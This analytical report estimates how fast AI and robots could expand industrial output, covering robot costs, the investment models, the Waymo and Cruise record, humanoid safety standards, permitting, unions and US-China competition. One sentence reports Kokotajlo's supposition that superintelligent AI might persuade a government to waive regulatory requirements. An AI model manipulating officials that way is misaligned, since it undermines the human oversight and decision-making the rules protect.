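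Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks can do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and by then he expects AI to have found ways to do the rest. That would take 4.3 doublings, or about four years at his emergency rate. If people had to do one task in five, production could grow only fivefold before it ran out of workers, which would take about two years. The argument also assumes that freed workers can learn the remaining tasks and are in the right place to do them, which Lee doubts for jobs like the one at the mine in Chile.

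## How much investment the estimates assume

In calculating growth rates, Binder assumes that owners reinvest everything their machines produce. Investors first have to pay for the early robots and automated factories, and how much they are willing to pay depends on how much income a robot can generate.

### What a robot costs and earns

Todd starts from a robot price of $100,000 and assumes that it falls 20% each time production doubles, as the price of solar power did. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase in production, bring the price down to about $10,000, roughly what a car costs to make. The result depends heavily on the 20% rate, and Todd found rates of 5% to 40% in other industries. At 5% the robot would cost $60,000 after ten doublings, and at 40% it would cost $600.

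For a $10,000 robot, wear and maintenance cost about $0.80 an hour, and electricity adds $0.03. The AI costs up to $10 an hour at early 2025 prices, but Todd expects that to fall threefold a year, to about $0.12 after four years. The robot would then cost less than $1 an hour to run.

Someone has to buy the robots while they are still expensive. If the ten doublings of cumulative production start from 10,000 robots, at a price of $100,000 each, the robots built along the way cost about $160 billion in total. If the price is still $100,000 after 100,000 robots and the ten doublings start there, the total is ten times as large.

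Some robots are already much cheaper. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for Optimus. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, according to Denain and Rivière, and the simplest models cost about $1,600. None of these robots can do a factory worker's job.

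*AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) describes Agility's Digit robot, which has worked eight-hour shifts since early 2025 at a bearing plant in South Carolina that rents it. Agility says Digit costs $10 to $12 an hour to run and could cost $2 or $3 once production grows. Its investor materials assume that customers pay about $8,500 a month for a robot, compared with $30 an hour for a worker. At those rates, a robot has to do about 280 hours of human work a month to be worth renting, but one eight-hour shift every day comes to only 240 hours. Beer, an investor, discounts Agility's numbers because the company is preparing to list its shares.

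Six years before his conversation with Cotra, Lee watched Starship's wheeled robots carry lunch at four miles an hour and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering work needed to make the robots reliable, the cost of people to maintain them, and thin margins.

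A robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker on each of three shifts would earn much more than one delivering lunch. But Lee adds that for most factory tasks, a simpler, cheaper machine can already do 90% of the work if a person brings it the parts. A humanoid bought for such a task would save only the cost of that person's share of the work.

### Why the starting share matters so little

Binder has a simple model of how much outside money an automated economy would need. He treats it as a separate sector that reinvests all its output, so its capital (robots, machines and buildings) grows at the maximum growth rate *g*. The rest of the economy also gives it a share *s* of GDP each year. If GDP is *Y*, the sector's capital after *t* years is

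*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes *v* dollars of capital, that happens when *K* reaches *vY*, and solving for the time gives

*t* = ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)/*g*.

The American economy has about $3 of capital per dollar of yearly output, so *v* is 3. Binder takes 13% of GDP as a rough upper limit on *s*, because the United States now invests that much in physical capital. Most of the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services, which wouldn't help to build robots. The table gives the years until output doubles.

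| Share of GDP invested | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

With *g* at 0.6, the sector doubles its own capital about every 14 months, so halving outside investment adds about one doubling, or 14 months. Cutting it 130-fold, from a 13% share to 0.1%, adds only eight years. At the 13% share, outside investors pay for about a fifth of the capital that exists when output doubles, compared with less than half of 1% at the 0.1% share, and the sector builds the rest itself.

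The growth rate matters much more, and two things could lower it. Owners might take some of the profits instead of reinvesting them. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months instead of about every year. A small sector might also be unable to grow at the full rate. About $30 billion a year, or 0.1% of American GDP, is roughly the price of one leading chip plant. A sector that size would have to buy its chips and steel from companies that still employ people, and could grow only as fast as those companies supplied it.

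### Why the first doubling is slow

The simple model also assumes that the rest of the economy can supply whatever the automated sector needs. But few companies make machine tools, and spending more can't quickly change that. Binder's fuller model, which covers 71 industries, accounts for such supply limits. In it, a hypothetical planner decides at each moment which industries to expand, while consumption and foreign trade stay at current levels.

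The choice of final products hardly affects the result, because the planner does best by first moving to the mix of industries that grows fastest and switching to the desired products only at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the detour a driver makes to reach a motorway on a long trip.

The mix changes quickly, and output of machinery and metals doubles within months because America makes so little of them now. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs it.

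Energy output doubles in 4.3 years if machines keep their present working hours, or in 2.4 years if they run around the clock. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix, so the next doubling takes only 1.4 years with round-the-clock operation.

These times assume that a new factory starts work as soon as someone pays for it. Binder thinks a realistic average delay is 0.3 to 0.5 years, because the best projects now build a large plant in about six months and robots could build at night. The next table gives the years until energy output first doubles after adding delays and a limit on the share of output the economy invests, with machines running around the clock.

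| Most the economy invests | No delay | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% of GDP or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder's summary estimate is four to five years. At 50% investment with a half-year delay, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Investing more than about 70% doesn't help, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster.

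Binder assumes a high saving rate. American private investment is about 18% of GDP, and most of that replaces things that wear out. At 20%, the first doubling takes just under six years even without delays. China has invested about 40% of its GDP for most of the past two decades, so 30% is achievable, but no large economy has come close to 70%. If consumption stayed constant, the economy would invest over 60% of its output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. Binder doesn't expect any country to do that. He expects a military race to raise saving and attractive new consumer goods to lower it, and doesn't try to predict the net effect.

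His estimate of four to five years also depends on running machines around the clock. With present working hours, a half-year delay would probably push the first doubling to about six years.

Robots are not the main expense. In the model their number passes 20 million around year 4, and at $30,000 each they would cost $600 billion in total. But Binder expects investors to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. The fall in robot prices that Todd expects could therefore come later than the learning curve suggests.

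### How much money each estimate needs

The estimates make different assumptions about who pays and require very different sums. The last column below is a rough calculation from the robot prices above and an American GDP of about $31 trillion. On Todd's curve, the price of a robot falls to about $2,500 by the time production reaches a billion a year.

| Estimate | What it assumes about money | Rough sum per year |
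|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | No limit once demand jumps | $50 to $200 billion for 5 to 10 million robots |
| Todd | Very high profits draw in car makers | $2.5 trillion for a billion robots |
| Kokotajlo | Owners refit their factories within months | At least as much as Todd |
| Forethought | Factories reinvest all the value they add | $2.6 trillion, for American manufacturing |
| Binder, simple model | 0.1% to 13% of GDP from outside | $30 billion to $4 trillion |
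| Binder, full model | 30% to 70% of GDP | $9 to $22 trillion |

Todd's $2.5 trillion is about the cost of 90 million cars at $28,000 each, so a world that spent as much on robots as it now spends on cars could pay for his billion robots. Denain and Rivière's study assumes unlimited money, which is also a fairly mild assumption, because the robots themselves would cost a small fraction of what technology companies already invest.

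Binder's estimate requires much more investment because it covers an expansion of the whole economy. Lee gives no figure, but calls physical automation capital-intensive and doubts that the returns will be high enough to attract money quickly.

### What investors are paying for now

Companies are already spending heavily on AI before its full profits arrive. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in the full year, a little over 2% of American GDP, though some of the money goes abroad. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Bank of America thinks the biggest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027.

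Robotics gets far less investment. Understanding AI's *19 robotics companies to watch*, from the newsletter Lee writes for, counts $31.8 billion raised by at least 621 robotics companies in the first half of 2026, excluding Waymo. American start-ups of all kinds raised $412.7 billion in the same six months, according to Axios (2026). The four technology companies spend $31.8 billion in about two weeks.

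Investment is growing quickly, however. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* cites $9.9 billion of venture capital for robotics start-ups in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) reports that funding in China for embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) rose fivefold to nearly $14 billion in the first half. The investors include the carmakers SAIC and BAIC, whose plants could one day make the robots.

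Robotics funding at the first-half pace equals about 0.2% of American GDP a year. In Binder's simple model with *g* at 0.6, that rate gives a first doubling in about 11 years, and spending at the data-centre rate would give one in about 7. Both times are shorter than current investment supports, because much of the robotics money pays for research and prototypes, and data centres are a small part of what a self-expanding economy needs.

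Data centres also show that more money doesn't always bring faster construction. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In Binder's model, more investment doesn't always speed construction at high saving rates either, because the output of the factories that make equipment becomes the limit.

### Whether investors would move before robots are proven

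The data-centre boom shows that companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an uncertain technology, but that shareholders get nervous. The four companies lost $900 billion of market value in one day after their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Three of them spent more cash than they brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

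Companies building data centres already have customers. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and the company says it can't meet the demand for its data centres. Humanoid makers mostly sell to researchers and entertainers, so a similar investment boom in robots would have to rely on expected demand for longer. Some firms, including Tesla, are already taking that risk. Renting out robots, as Agility does, lets cautious factories try them, but the maker then has to finance every robot.

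Falling prices also give buyers a reason to wait. On Todd's curve, a $100,000 robot would cost about $51,000 after three doublings, or 21 months at the recent pace of one every seven months. A robot that works one 2,000-hour shift a year as fast as a person saves $60,000 a year in wages, so waiting 21 months would save a buyer $49,000 on the price but lose $105,000 in wage savings. But a robot as slow as those at ZhaoFeng saves only $24,000 a year, or $42,000 in 21 months, so waiting is better even before counting repair costs. If most buyers wait, production grows more slowly and prices fall more slowly.

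Investing before full automation can still shorten the lag. Suppose a country put 1% of GDP a year into automated factories, starting four years before machines could run them alone and continuing afterwards. People would staff the factories until the machines could take over. The simple model then gives a first doubling 6.6 years after full automation instead of 8.7. Binder expects some investment to shift this way before AGI arrives, which would speed up the transition he models. He also expects investors to hesitate at first and early automated construction to be slow. His model leaves out all of these effects because he finds them at least as hard to estimate as the construction delays.

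## Regulation, safety approval and the pace of adoption

A company with enough money and working robots may still need permission to use them. The shortest estimate assumes it gets permission at once. In his reply to Todd's post, Kokotajlo supposed that the government would waive regulatory requirements, perhaps because superintelligent AI had persuaded it to. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and the places that allowed it would make enormous profits.

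Todd sees two ways society could hold back demand. Institutions may require robots to do some jobs better than people, as they do with self-driving cars, which could add "some more years". A massive backlash could also lead governments to ban robots from many uses. His five-year figure includes neither effect. Lee expects approval to take time even when the technology works. He thinks Waymo has a working self-driving system but that most taxis still won't be driverless for years.

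None of them says how many years the rules alone would add.

### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the best-documented case of a robot that needed public approval.

| Date | Waymo's progress |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | First ride on public roads with no driver, in Austin |
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix |
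| May 2023 | About 10,000 rides a week |
| August 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours |
| August 2024 | About 100,000 paid rides a week, with some 700 cars |
| December 2025 | About 450,000 paid rides a week, with some 2,500 cars |

Arizona had few requirements for Waymo, while California required permits from two separate agencies. Arizona got the service almost three years earlier, as Binder's argument predicts. But Waymo stayed small in Phoenix during those years, even though Arizona's rules would have let it grow. Most of the wait was therefore probably for better software and cheaper operation rather than permission.

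Once growth started, Waymo's rides doubled about every four and a half months up to August 2024 and about every seven months after that, roughly the pace of humanoid production. Americans take very roughly 70 million ride-hailing trips a week, so Waymo would need a little over six more doublings to carry half of them. At seven months each, that would take nearly four years, which fits Lee's "years" but is much shorter than the decade that came before.

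Approval can also be withdrawn. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because regulators thought the company had withheld information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Starship's delivery robots faced fewer legal obstacles. Virginia legalised them in 2017, two years before they started delivering lunches at George Mason University, where Lee later saw them. By the company's count, they passed a million deliveries in January 2021 and nine million in autumn 2025, with a fleet of about 2,700. Cumulative deliveries doubled about every 18 months, much more slowly than Waymo's rides. Regulation can't explain much of this slower growth, which supports Lee's suspicion that repairs and thin margins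 held the company back.

### Private factories and public streets

An American manufacturer doesn't need a licence to put a robot on its line. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard written specifically for robots and doesn't approve machines before use. It inspects workplaces and fines employers who fail to protect their staff. Car makers have faced much tighter limits. A car without a steering wheel generally needs an exemption from the usual safety standards, and for years federal law let each company sell only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

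A factory owner also decides who comes in. The owner can train the staff, fence off the robots, keep the lighting constant and stop the line when something goes wrong, whereas Waymo's cars have to cope with whatever is on the road. For these reasons, approval would probably take less time in a factory than it has for Waymo.

Outside factories, safety regulation matters because trucks carry parts on public roads, and building sites and power lines are often close to the public. Regulators also oversee how some products are made. Makers of drugs and aircraft parts, for example, must get important process changes approved.

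Factories full of identical robots also share a weakness with Cruise, because a single fault in a control system running millions of robots could affect them all, and a regulator or insurer might want them all switched off. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and American airlines couldn't fly it for 20 months. Factories might avoid this by running several different controllers, though they would then learn less from each other's experience.

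### The problem with switching a humanoid off

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition. A factory can keep people away from the robot with a fence, make the robot slow down and stop when someone approaches, or limit how hard it can press or strike a person.

A robot has to stop before a person reaches it. Suppose it takes half a second to detect someone and stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time, and a robot arm moving at one metre a second covers up to 0.5 metres. The robot therefore has to start responding when the person is at least 1.3 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors.

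Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe, because brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a 1.7-metre robot takes a second to fall, a person walking towards it covers 1.6 metres in that time, in addition to the first 0.8. Adding the robot's height gives a safe distance of about 4.1 metres. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size two-legged robot that is walking. Lee also mentioned the danger of robots falling on people.

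ISO has begun work on a separate standard for robots that need power to stay upright. Until factories have a standard they trust, they can put humanoids behind a barrier, as Agility has done with Digit, or choose wheeled robots with a wide, heavy base. The reason to buy a humanoid is that it can replace one worker on a line without changes to the rest. A barrier removes much of that advantage, because the owner would have to automate a whole area at once.

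The European Union's Machinery Regulation adds another check from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Makers of most machines can still assess their own products, but an independent body has to assess a machine if its safety functions use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this covers a network that stops learning before the maker sells it.

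A robot maker could avoid having a neural network assessed as part of the safety system by using a simple laser scanner and a stop circuit for safety, and the network for everything else. That is harder for a humanoid if a learned controller keeps it from falling on people. The safety assessment applies to a design, so it adds no time to making each extra robot. But the learning curve depends on frequent redesign, and a maker that changed its safety system every few months would need a new assessment each time.

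All of these rules protect people who are near robots. Once a factory has no workers, they protect few people, mainly visitors and neighbours. Safety rules therefore slow adoption while people and robots share a building, and give owners a reason to shorten that period.

### Permits for buildings and power

Power lines face much longer waits. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, transmission lines take seven to ten years on average, most of it spent on permits. The institute also notes that New York's first 28 subway stations took less than five years, while a three-station extension a century later took 17.

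Binder expects electricity generation to double about four or five years after AGI arrives. A new power line that a utility applied for on the day AGI arrived would open two to six years later. Builders could put power stations next to factories instead, but these need approval too. AEI's *America's AI Future Needs Faster Permitting* lists the bodies involved in approving an ordinary gas plant, including two federal agencies, local zoning boards, state environmental agencies and utility regulators, and sometimes the Army Corps of Engineers.

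Kokotajlo assumes that a government could simply waive these approvals. Anthropic, which needs a lot of power for its own data centres, argues that the executive branch could clear the way for AI infrastructure without new authority from Congress, but states and towns control many of the approvals on AEI's list. Governments do sometimes move quickly without dropping their safety checks. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, partly because the stages of testing overlapped. A similar effort for power stations would probably require a crisis or a military race.

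Data centres are the closest current test of Binder's view that rules slow a very profitable build-out without stopping it, and the evidence so far supports that view. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. It calls the lead fragile because of limits on permits and grid capacity.

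Permits cause less delay when a company can apply for them early, before it spends much money. But if the economy doubled every year and approval took seven years, builders would have to apply today for enough plants to raise capacity 128-fold. No agency could review that many applications at human speed, although AI could help if the law allowed it.

Approvals that come after construction, such as a grid connection or a final inspection, slow growth more than earlier ones because they leave a finished plant idle. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, each extra year between paying for equipment and using it adds about three years to the time until energy output first doubles, because idle machines can't help make the next ones.

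According to a summary of an interview with Binder, which Grilo shared online, output would still double roughly every year under "heavy regulation". The data partly support this, because American factories already followed pollution and safety rules in 2017, so his tables include the cost of complying with them. The tables don't show what would happen if a regulator took seven years to decide or refused approval.

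### Workers who object

Factory workers can also refuse to work with robots. In January 2026 Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it would use Atlas humanoid robots at its car plant in Georgia from 2028. They would start by sorting parts and move on to assembly by 2030. The union at its South Korean plants replied that not a single robot would enter without an agreement between the union and management.

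That union doesn't represent the workers in Georgia, where the robots are supposed to go first, so Binder's prediction that the build-out will move to more permissive places may come true within a single company. Workers at the Korean plants could still hold out for job guarantees, and moving all production abroad would be expensive for Hyundai.

Unions and their allies often ask for a person to stay on the job rather than for machines to be kept out. The contract covering dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck, but the governor vetoed it. Rules like these would barely affect the date when the world makes a billion robots a year, but they would directly delay manufacturing without any human labour for as long as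 they stayed in force.

Opposition may be weak during the first years of a boom. Binder thinks more people might take factory jobs then, because physical goods would become more valuable and there would be too few robots to make them. Unions could use that shortage to bargain for higher pay or for limits on later automation. Unions would lose influence afterwards, and voters might too. He points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and would no longer need them as either in an automated economy.

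### Whether competition would defeat the rules

Binder argues that restraint won't last. If one American state bans the robots, companies will build factories in neighboring states. If the United States gives them up, China will gain a far larger industrial base. If both countries give them up, they will still have to stop every other country from importing or developing them, and the temptation to use them will never go away.

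*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview, similarly predicts "enormous pressure" to be first because of the economic and military advantages. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of its rival's might be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. They also ask whether authoritarian states, which may have a structural advantage in building industry, could win the industrial race even if they lose the race to AGI.

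The pressure depends on how fast a lead grows. Binder says a two-year head start means four times the production if output doubles every year. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates under several assumptions, with machines running around the clock apart from maintenance. The last column of the table shows the lead each rate implies.

| Assumptions | Doubling time | Lead from a two-year head start |
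|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, no delays | 10.5 months | 4.9 times |
| The above, with costlier mining and energy and with building delays | 14 months | 3.3 times |
| The above, with people consuming part of the output | 26 months | 1.9 times |

All three rows describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In Binder's model of the years before the economy reaches that mix, with half of output invested and a half-year delay, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. A country that started 2.3 years late would have doubled its energy output by the time the leader had quadrupled its own, so the leader would be ahead by a factor of two rather than five.

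This gives a cautious country some time to watch its rival and change its policy, at least if the rival is no larger. A small permissive country would be even less of a threat at first. If it started with 1% of a large country's output and had to build everything itself, it would need 6.6 doublings to match that output, or about 12 years on these figures. It could grow faster by importing machine tools and robots, but only if other countries sold them.

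Binder also says that a country that allowed the robots would be "vastly richer within a few years". His own model makes that doubtful for ordinary people, because it holds their living standards constant while industry expands, and he expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. Voters in neighboring countries would see new factories and higher prices there before they saw any benefit, so the temptation to follow might come mostly from the military advantage until the second or third doubling.

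Competition makes a ban in one country unlikely to be permanent. It is weaker evidence that the build-out would start soon, because several governments could each hesitate for years while no rival was far enough ahead to force them to act. Partial restrictions might not delay it much either. In Binder's simple model, cutting outside investment from 13% of GDP to 0.1% means output doubles in about twelve years instead of about five, provided the small sector can still buy everything it needs.

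### What a joint limit would need

A joint US-Chinese limit would be easiest to enforce early on, while a few countries make most of the inputs. China dominates humanoids and magnets, and Taiwan's TSMC makes its leading AI chips with lithography machines that only one Dutch company can supply. If the US and China agreed, and the Taiwanese and Dutch governments cooperated, a third country would struggle to build an automated economy for many years. Binder is right that the US and China would have to stop everyone else, but at first they might be able to do that by controlling exports rather than policing every factory in the world.

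Cutting off the AI that runs the robots could be quicker still. Binder notes that the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release, because of the model's hacking abilities. A cutoff works for robots that depend on a distant data centre, but not for robots running a model that anyone can download.

The governments would also have to agree on what to limit. Fanuc's robots already build robots for weeks without anyone present, and nobody proposes to ban that. The governments could cap the total number of robots, or the number used to make more robots. Satellites can easily spot large factories and power stations, which would help inspectors, but they can't show whether people or machines are working inside.

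Limiting AI doesn't necessarily limit factories. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway AI progress. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade, but the economy still roughly doubles every year. A commenter on Todd's post imagined stricter limits, with the governments that control AGI deliberately slowing the pace of change and preventing others from developing it.

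The two kinds of limit would affect the lag differently. Under a deal like Plan A, companies could keep building robots while they waited for superintelligence, so fully automated manufacturing might arrive very soon after superintelligence or even before it. The lag from human-level AI could be longer than without a deal, because less capable AI would be designing the robots and running the factories. The stricter arrangement would lengthen the lags from both human-level AI and superintelligence for as long as the governments could maintain it.
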